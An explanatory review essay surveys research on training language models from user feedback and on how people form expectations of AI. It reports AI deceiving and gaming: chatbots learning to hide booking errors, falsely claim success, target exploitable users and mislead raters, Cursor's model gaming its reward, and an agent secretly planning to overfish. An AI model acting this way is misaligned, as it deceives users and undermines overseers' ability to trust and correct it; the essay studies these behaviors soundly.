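In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it further on approval from simulated users. Other language models played these users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and trained it again, until the ratings stopped rising. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Unlike standard RLHF, it doesn't require comparing two answers, so it suits the thumbs-up buttons in real products.

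In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot mentioned the error, and over several rounds it learned not to mention it. Instead, it sometimes told the user that the booking had gone through, and sometimes asked for more details as if it had never tried to book the flight. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

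A made-up example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the chatbot honestly reports 98 of 100 failed bookings and claims success in the other 2. Users give a thumbs up to 10% of the honest reports and 80% of the false claims, or about 10 honest reports and 1.6 false claims. False claims are then 2% of all answers but 14% of the approved ones. If the developer trains the next version to imitate approved answers, it will falsely claim success 14% of the time. If the developer repeats the process, the next two versions will do so 57% and 91% of the time. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the chatbot occasionally makes a false claim by chance. A real traveler would discover the false claim at the airport, long after rating the conversation.

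The other three settings worked in much the same way.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing about an error | To hide the error or steer the user away from booking |
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Advice on a risky choice | Having gone ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
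| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These rewards came from the simulation, and Williams and colleagues concede that the reward for risky choices is unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show that a standard training method will teach a model to find and exploit such weaknesses if users have them, but not how many users do. Harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the results weren't limited to one small model. Formal work on influence incentives suggests that longer horizons can make harmful behavior worse, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to increase the harm.

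### Exploiting two users in a hundred

Most people probably wouldn't approve of a therapist encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could do this without an explicit label such as "gullible", by using other differences between the two groups.

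A company would have trouble noticing this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected most of the harmful training, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot's scores didn't change. When the researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer who trusted it could have been misled too.

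The attempted fixes helped only in some cases. Mixing in examples of safe behavior, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which made a harmful model look safer.

The researchers also had another language model filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. Training still rewards any behavior that wins approval and passes the filter, so it tends to favor harmful behavior that the filter misses. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that were left.

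### How a small bias in ratings grows

Real raters are less lopsided than these simulated ones, but a modest bias can be enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They started from a standard idealization of RLHF, in which training turns the original model π_base into a new one, π, that gives answer y to prompt x with probability

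π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)).

Here r is the reward model's score, and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer one point more than every correction. With β = 1, the odds of agreeing go up by a factor of about 2.7, and the model now agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. The increase is largest on questions where the model was unsure to begin with. If it originally agreed only 1% of the time, the same bias raises that to 3% with β = 1 and 7% with β = 2.

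Agreement increases if the weights exp(βr) are higher on average for agreeing answers than for corrections. When β is small, this means that agreeing answers have the higher average score. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise the average weight of agreeing answers above that of corrections, even if corrections have the higher average score. A developer who compares only average scores could therefore approve a reward model that later increases agreement.

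Shapira and colleagues found that such biases are common in reward models and that they shifted behavior in every configuration tested. They calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making the model more sycophantic, though this would not remove the sycophancy it started with. The same mechanism may have operated in public products, since OpenAI blamed a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

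### Whether training teaches models to fool human raters

The best-known experiment with human raters has a serious flaw. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They paid 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, to judge the story answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The raters had up to three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

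After training, people approved of the answers more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the story task, the researchers used a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, and the share of people's judgments that were wrong rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. According to the judges, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests judges tended to run.

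In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story. The model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so sounding convincing was about the only way to score well. When the researchers reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on the older model too.

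They did not repeat the human judging or rerun the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows much about how often ordinary RLHF does so. Their view seems fair, but Wen and colleagues' judges did accept more wrong answers, and products can also lack the information needed to give or check an answer. A travel chatbot without current opening hours can give the right closing time only by luck, and a reward model without those hours can't check it.

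### Training on real users' reactions

Companies have since trained chatbots on what their users do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can add to messages from Meta's chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots, trained with no weight, a little weight or more weight on hearts. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

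| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely to get one. In a small case of feedback gaming, the chatbot trained with the most weight on hearts began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes several times in a row. Both chatbots trained on hearts also became more effusive and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so training on it did little to encourage accuracy.

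The three chatbots ran at the same time with randomly assigned users, so the extra hearts must have come from changes in the chatbot, not from a drift in what users would accept. But the trial couldn't show whether people who spend months with an effusive chatbot come to expect effusiveness. Han and colleagues also recommend using predicted hearts, together with other checks, to decide which new versions to release. This would select whole models by how people react to them. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, that kind of outer selection sped up changes in users.

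One round of training on user ratings is enough to change a model's character. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot answers two years earlier to train versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers then invited 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, to talk to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred the versions trained on ratings to the standard model and to one given only a description of the user. Those versions were also wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Tailoring a model to each person's own ratings added little beyond training it on everyone's ratings combined.

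Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated people ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real ones, but they predicted individual choices poorly, raised different topics, and reacted differently as conversations went on. This is a reason to be careful with the therapy and booking results. Simulated users can show that training exploits a given weakness, but they are a poor guide to how common that weakness is.

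Cursor, which makes a tool for programming with AI, has run the fastest loop of this kind. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects users' responses to its coding model, retrains it and can release a new version every five hours. In a trial, users' projects kept 2.3% more of the model's edits, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. At first, the company discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples never counted against it. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The amount of editing fell sharply until the company changed the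 reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when dealing with real users, because people who need working code will complain. This is plausible for programming, where mistakes tend to come to light, but less so for a companion chatbot whose flattery people enjoy. Even at Cursor, the company caught the drop in editing through its own monitoring.

A developer can make it harder for a model to game user reactions by looking at more than one. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts several user behaviors over different lengths of time. If one of these behaviors turns out to reward a trick, the developer can count that behavior against the model.

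None of these experiments shows that anyone's standards changed permanently. Williams and colleagues' chatbot changed what simulated users believed during a conversation, for example by convincing them that they had a ticket. Wen and colleagues' models led people to believe that wrong answers were right. These were changes in belief, and they might not have made people any less angry if they had learned the truth. Nobody asked Meta's or Cursor's users, before or after, what they thought an AI ought to do.

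### Stories about AI as training data

People's expectations can also influence an AI through the text it is trained on, without any ratings. Language models learn by predicting text, including science fiction about murderous computers, news about chatbots that went wrong and research papers on how advanced AI might deceive its makers. In the process, they learn how AIs in those texts tend to behave. When a developer later tells a model to act as an AI assistant, it may behave like the AIs in those texts. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against what the people in charge of the AI want. Most people who write about deceitful AIs presumably disapprove of the deceit, but a model could learn that AIs are expected to deceive people without learning that the writers think this is wrong.

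*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of this idea. The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced documents that mentioned AI, or hostile nonhuman minds like HAL 9000, with other text. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus roughly 1% of artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

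The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios, with some 2,800 documents of each kind for each of these scenarios. The rest had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect carried over to new situations.

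| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that negative stories about AI make models misbehave is weaker than the paper's subtitle, *AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment*, suggests. Training on thousands of documents about each situation raised misaligned choices by only 6 points, to 51%, and the effect didn't carry over to other situations. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so this result needn't mean that the model had learned to prefer misbehavior. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter also took out neutral and favorable discussion, so it isn't clear that the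 negative stories caused the difference.

The evidence for good examples is much stronger, since the drop from 45% to 9% is large and carried over to new situations. Many of these documents show an AI considering the harmful option, rejecting it and explaining why. Tice and colleagues suggest that this works better than leaving out writing about AI, because a model trained on almost none of it has no examples to follow when the stakes are high. If so, people needn't stop writing about the dangers of AI, and developers could add good examples instead of trying to remove every bad one. Adding good examples lowered the models' average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. It also didn't prevent "emergent misalignment", in which a model becomes broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code.

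### What models learn about the people who use them

Text about AI also describes its users, and companies now publish reports on how people use and misuse their chatbots. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested what a model learns from such descriptions. They took 1,625 uses of AI from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic and had a language model write documents about them, each in four versions that kept the task the same but changed the users' main motive. For example, a researcher who asks an AI for a literature review might want to help others, advance her own career honestly, just get the review done, or mislead funders by leaving out contrary evidence. They then trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter chatbot model, on more than 12,000 documents of each kind.

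The copy that had read about exploitative users became suspicious. It saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so in at most 2%. The researchers also had the models play a trust game, in which a player starts with $10 and sends any part of it to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner decides how much to return. When the partner was a person with a record of keeping nearly everything, the suspicious copy sent an average of $0.08. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record determined the return. So its caution was directed at people rather than at risk in general. It was even warier of people who use AI assistants, sending $3.70 to an AI user with a good record and $7.30 to an ordinary person with the same record.

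The suspicious copy also behaved worse itself. In a simulated fishery, five AI agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the stock returns to 100 tons every time. Groups of five unmodified models kept fish in the lake for the full year. When the researchers replaced one of them with the suspicious copy, all 15 groups ran out of fish, after 3.7 months on average. In one run, this agent agreed to the 10-ton limit and then privately planned to catch 12, because the excess "can be easily explained away". When the replacement was a copy trained on stories of helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

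Part of the harm may come from the training procedure. Groups made up only of copies trained on helpful users lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, worse than the unmodified models. The extra training also lowered some ability scores and left the models prone to formatting errors, which a short repair step reduced but didn't eliminate. Most of the main results held when the researchers repeated the experiments on another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. But the suspicious OLMo copy expected slightly more money back from strangers than the trusting one did, although it sent them less.

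Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on some of Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI, which makes their study a partial, independent test of self-fulfilling misalignment. This copy rarely endorsed negative claims about users and seldom planned to mislead the others in the fishery, but only 5 of the 15 groups that included one such copy lasted the year. Training on documents about bad AI made the model a worse partner, but in a different way from training on documents about bad users.

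### Small models and later training

Tice and colleagues used models far smaller than commercial ones. They trained each version only once because a run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so small differences, such as the 6-point rise, could be due to chance. Larger models wouldn't necessarily be less affected. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which models partly reverted to what they had first learned, and larger models reverted more.

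Later training may remove the harm from bad examples while preserving the benefit of good ones. Companies normally train a model further to be helpful and safe before offering it to the public as a chatbot, and Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this with all four of their models. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also did somewhat better than the ordinary one. The researchers think that early contact with bad behavior may make it easier for later training to correct. However, the harm persisted when they added the bad documents near the end of the first stage of training.

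Their safety training dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic requests, and included little on deception or power-seeking. It also didn't include the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. A company that trained directly against deception might close much of the gap between 34% and 9% without any special documents.

Kumar and colleagues' experiment provides less evidence on this objection, because they gave the new documents to finished chatbots, with little training afterward that could have undone the effect. They also found that exploitative users needed to feature in only 1% of the added text to change a model's beliefs. At that level, the model endorsed the negative description of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary web text alone. This finding has the same limitation, because in a developer's full training process, much more text and training would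 follow.

Kumar and colleagues found signs that later training changes a model's assumptions about its users. An early version of OLMo mostly described people as using AI to get tasks done, while the finished version mostly described them as pursuing their own legitimate goals. The leading commercial models they tested also gave legitimate self-interest as the most common motive. So public reports of fraud and misuse had not, at least by then, led those models to describe most users as dishonest.

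## Single-session experiments on how people form expectations of AI

People pick up beliefs about AI from what others write, as language models do, and revise those beliefs when they use AI. In sessions of an hour or less, researchers can test what changes these beliefs by randomly assigning what each person reads or which AI they use.

Suppose researchers pick half of 200 travelers at random and warn them that a chatbot guesses closing times. By the end of the session, 60% of the warned travelers have looked up a museum's hours themselves, compared with 30% of the others. Because the warning was assigned at random, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so the warning is the likely cause of the difference. But the researchers couldn't tell from one session whether the travelers would still be checking a month later, after dozens of correct answers.

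### How a description changes a conversation

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues in which people's expectations and an AI's behavior shaped each other. The researchers asked 310 people to talk to a mental health support chatbot for up to half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Each person first read one of three descriptions of the chatbot. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, one group read that it had no motives and just completed text. Another group read that it had empathy because of its training, and the third read that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. Half of each group then talked to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and the other half talked to ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows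 fixed rules.

Afterward, 88% of the people who had read that the chatbot was caring believed the description they had read, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. Liu suggests that the negative description made people suspicious in general, so they formed their own opinion. People who had read the caring description also rated the chatbot's advice more highly.

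The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who expected a caring chatbot wrote to it more warmly, it replied more warmly, and the effect grew as the conversation went on. People who expected manipulation wrote more negatively and got more negative replies. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so its replies tend to match the user's tone. Nobody retrained it during the experiment, and its replies changed only because people wrote different things to it. Someone who expected warmth therefore got real evidence of warmth that she had helped to produce. Scientific American reports that this feedback was absent with ELIZA, while MIT News says only that the effects were stronger with GPT-3. Either result makes sense if the feedback depends on the chatbot picking up the user's tone.

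People were randomly assigned a description of the chatbot, but whether they believed it was not random. If people who thought the chatbot was manipulative had worse conversations, the bad conversations may have led some of them to believe the description. Comparing the three assigned groups is therefore safer than comparing people who believed the description with people who doubted it.

Descriptions can also lead people to infer things that nobody told them. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. In some versions, Corion was autonomous. It could turn itself on and had once stopped its calculations to read about wind. In others, it was sentient and had felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze. Participants then read that Corion's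 boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, before answering questions about Corion and AI in general.

In one experiment, people read only about whether Corion had feelings. Those who read that it did rated its autonomy, such as its ability to control itself and choose its own goals, about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it didn't. In two later experiments, everyone read whether Corion had each trait, and the inference from feelings to autonomy was much weaker. So a company that says its companion chatbot expresses emotions may lead users to assume that it also has its own goals, unless the company says otherwise.

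Describing Corion as sentient changed people's answers more (by 0.90 standard deviations on average) than describing it as autonomous did (0.70). (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Much of this change came from questions about Corion itself, where participants were partly repeating what they had just read. The descriptions had smaller effects on opinions about AI in general, mostly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation in the two simpler experiments. Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, while describing it as sentient did so in only one. Support for banning some kinds of advanced AI rose with sentience in one experiment, fell in another and didn't change in the third. Describing a single AI seems to be a weak and unreliable way to change what people want from AI policy.

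### What people infer from a single answer

People who use an AI have to guess from a few answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people do this the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f),

the probability that a person gives to model f answering question x correctly, after she has seen its answer to another question, x′. It is a predictive expectation in numerical form.

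To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly. People then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, including law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, such as one about a TV sitcom and one about arithmetic, people didn't change their estimate at all. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

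Mistakes changed people's beliefs more often than successes did. When BERT predicted people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs, the average chance of changing someone's estimate was 46% for a wrong answer and 32% for a correct one. If a model answers a simple question about color correctly, people think no better of its chemistry, but if it gets the color wrong, they are more likely to doubt its chemistry too. This would be sensible with a human chemist. But language models can fail at things that look easy next to what they have just done. Llama-2 70B worked out a soccer player's final position after a series of swaps, then failed a problem with almost the same wording. People who had seen it succeed on one became more confident that it would solve the other.

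This is how a more capable model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance as

Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of a person's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model gets more answers right, but it also changes which questions people ask. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the weaker model learn to give it only arithmetic, and it is always right. Users of the stronger model see it do advanced calculus and assume it can do the rest. If they divide their questions equally among the three subjects, it is wrong a third of the time, even though it can do everything the weaker model can.

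The researchers then scored how well people's beliefs matched the actual performance of eight models. For each question, the score is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's belief that it would be right, and α sets how much the model's mistakes count. They averaged this over pairs of questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. With α = 1, the score suits someone who relies on a model whenever she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being right. With α = 99, it suits someone who needs to be 99% sure.

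| Model | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | Score for a user who needs 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes counted little and the worst when they counted heavily. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people still gave it roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions.

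The evidence that GPT-4 was worse than the other models is weak. At 99%, the best and worst models differed by only 0.013, and the researchers sampled just 500 pairs of questions and used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's clear advantage disappeared when mistakes had serious consequences.

These models date from about 2023, so we can't tell from the ranking whether people misjudge current models in the same way. A model that makes fewer mistakes does less damage when people trust it too much, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to predict. People may also have become better at judging what language models can do. Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting such data repeatedly for this reason.

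### How tone, detail and good news affect belief

Users can see how an answer is worded, even though they often can't check whether it is right. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested 304 Americans to see how much the wording matters. Each participant judged 24 claims. Half were factual, such as one about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and half were opinions from an online forum. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how true each claim was or how much they agreed with it, read an AI's response and then rated the claim again. The researchers had a language model write the responses in three tones, with either little detail or several sources, facts and statistics.

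| Tone of the response | Typical wording | Average movement toward the AI's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure", "might" | 10.6 points |
| Plain | No expression of doubt or certainty | 15.6 points |
| Emphatic | "Undoubtedly", "clearly" | 13.2 points |

Plain responses shifted people's views the most. People were also more likely to switch sides after a plain response than after a hedged one, but emphatic responses didn't increase switching compared with hedged ones. More detailed responses shifted views about 4 points further and made switching more likely. Views shifted less when people already held a strong view or when the claim was a matter of opinion.

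Companies get the most persuasive of these tones by default, because the language model wrote plainly unless the researchers asked for doubt or emphasis. Zhou and colleagues' trivia players also relied on plain statements about as often as on expressions of certainty. A chatbot that states closing times matter-of-factly may therefore persuade people better than one that insists it is right.

The AI was always right in the factual half of the experiment, so believing it raised the share of claims that participants judged correctly from 63% to 80%. The same tone would presumably make a wrong answer more convincing too. The experiment measured what participants believed about the claims, not about the AI, so it doesn't show whether they would expect more from the AI's next answer.

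People also seem to trust an AI more when they like what it tells them. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), 238 people played a simulated investment game and filled in questionnaires about personality and astrology. They then received predictions about their future as investors, supposedly from an AI, astrology or personality psychology. The predictions were fictitious, and participants were randomly assigned favorable or unfavorable ones. People rated the favorable predictions as more valid, reliable, useful and personal. This helps explain why sycophancy can survive training on ratings, because if people mistake a pleasant answer for a reliable one, they can reward flattery while trying to reward accuracy.

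### How people adapt what they ask and what they teach

People also learn how to use an AI from its behavior. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture with an AI image generator. Each person wrote at least 10 prompts, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of their $4 fee. The researchers randomly assigned some people to DALL-E 2 and others to its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. Participants didn't know which model they had, and the models kept no memory of earlier prompts, so only the participants could adapt.

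People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the difference grew over successive attempts. To find out how much the prompts mattered, the researchers ran both groups' prompts on both models. They used a similarity score from another AI model to measure how closely the results resembled the target.

| Who wrote the prompts | Results on DALL-E 2 | Results on DALL-E 3 |
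| --- | --- | --- |
| People using DALL-E 2 | Baseline | +0.0084 |
| People using DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (may be chance) | +0.0164 |

The total gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 was 0.0164, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Giving DALL-E 3 the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 produced 51% of the gain, and the different prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3 produced the other 49%. Those new prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so people had learned what DALL-E 3 in particular could do with extra description. The even split is only a rough estimate, because the total gain was small and the estimate of the prompts' share was imprecise.

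Another group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. DALL-E 3 normally worked this way for software developers, and the rewriting was meant to improve the images. In this task, it removed 58% of the benefit of the better model, often because GPT-4 added details people hadn't asked for or changed the meaning of their prompts. Rewriting also makes it harder for people to learn from their attempts, because they can no longer see how their own words affect the image.

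Jahani and colleagues compared separate groups, so no participant switched from an older model to a newer one. Someone with a year's practice on DALL-E 2 might keep writing short prompts for a while after switching. Still, the experiment shows why it is hard to measure how much a new model has improved. A company that compares users' results before and after the release will credit the model with whatever its users have learned, and one that tests the new model only on old prompts will miss what people could do with it after some practice.

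People also change their behavior when they know that an AI is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to play the game. These participants were more likely to reject unfair offers, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained anything.

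Developers who train an AI on people's choices usually assume that those choices reflect how people normally behave. In these experiments, the choices were closer to a normative expectation, because people held the AI's training examples to a stricter standard than they applied in ordinary play. Their reasons for doing so affect how far the result applies elsewhere. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) contrast two explanations: people may follow a social norm without much thought, or they may deliberately pursue their own gain. People following a norm might teach an AI to be fair even to strangers, while those pursuing their own gain would have less reason to do so when someone else will use the AI.

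Many people who press a thumbs-down button probably don't think of it as teaching. If the result carries over to chatbots, a company might get more reports of wrong closing times by telling users that their reports train the next version. The effect also persisted, which means that teaching an AI changed the people who taught it. Only longer trials could show whether they became permanently more demanding.

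### Which cues matter most

The word "machine" itself affects what people expect. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) found that people made choices that led to lower payoffs in all five of its economic games when their partner was an AI. Researchers call people's reluctance to cooperate with machines the machine penalty. An AI can overcome this penalty through its behavior, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026). In that experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Fair AI agents overcame the penalty, but selfish and altruistic ones didn't.

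The same cue can have different effects in different countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans, while the Americans cooperated with them less. The experiments on Corion and on tone had only American participants, so their results may not hold in other countries.

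People within one country also start with different expectations. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2024) surveyed 63 people from four English-speaking countries before they asked a chatbot about travel expenses, and found no expectation that they all shared. Some thought they could write naturally, while others expected to need keywords. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three systems. One always asked a full series of questions and succeeded in 29 of 66 conversations. Another always answered at once and succeeded in 35 of 61. The third judged from each person's wording which approach the person expected, and succeeded in 47 of 61. With so few people the exact rates are uncertain, but they suggest that a system can sometimes adapt to people's expectations instead of changing them.

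These experiments use different measures, so they can't rank the cues precisely. But several cues strongly affected people even though they were weak evidence of whether an AI's next answer would be right, including a sentence of introduction, a plain tone and a flattering prediction. An AI's successes and failures are better evidence, but people misread them when its abilities are unlike a person's. People adapted well in the image experiment, where they could compare each result with the target and try again within minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot for a museum's closing time can't check the answer unless she looks it up or goes there. Her expectations for next time probably depend more on how the company describes the chatbot and how the chatbot words its answers.

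## Randomised trials lasting weeks

Someone who enjoys a chatbot's jokes at first may be tired of them within a month. To detect such changes, researchers have to assign people to different AIs at random, keep them talking for days or weeks, and ask them the same questions at intervals.

The most informative work of this kind is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. It reports two trials with 3,534 UK adults, using five versions of a chatbot that differed in how much they tried to befriend the user. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. In both trials, the researchers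 also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or British policy, and whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. A third of the people in the main trial had already used AI for company or emotional support in the past year.

### A dial for warmth

All five versions ran on the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works on. Kirk and colleagues trained an extra list of numbers, a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply was friendly and personal and the other was distant. Adding the vector to the activations in one of the model's middle layers makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. The new activations are

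A + λv,

where A is the original activations, v is the vector and λ is the dose. Suppose three of the original numbers are 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5, and the matching numbers in the vector are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6. A full dose changes the originals to 0.6, −0.8 and −0.1, and half a dose changes them to 0.4, −0.9 and 0.2. The five versions used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model's own parameters stayed the same throughout.

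The researchers call the result of a positive dose "relationship-seeking", which describes how the chatbot writes, not anything it wants. Its replies had more humor, professed emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user.

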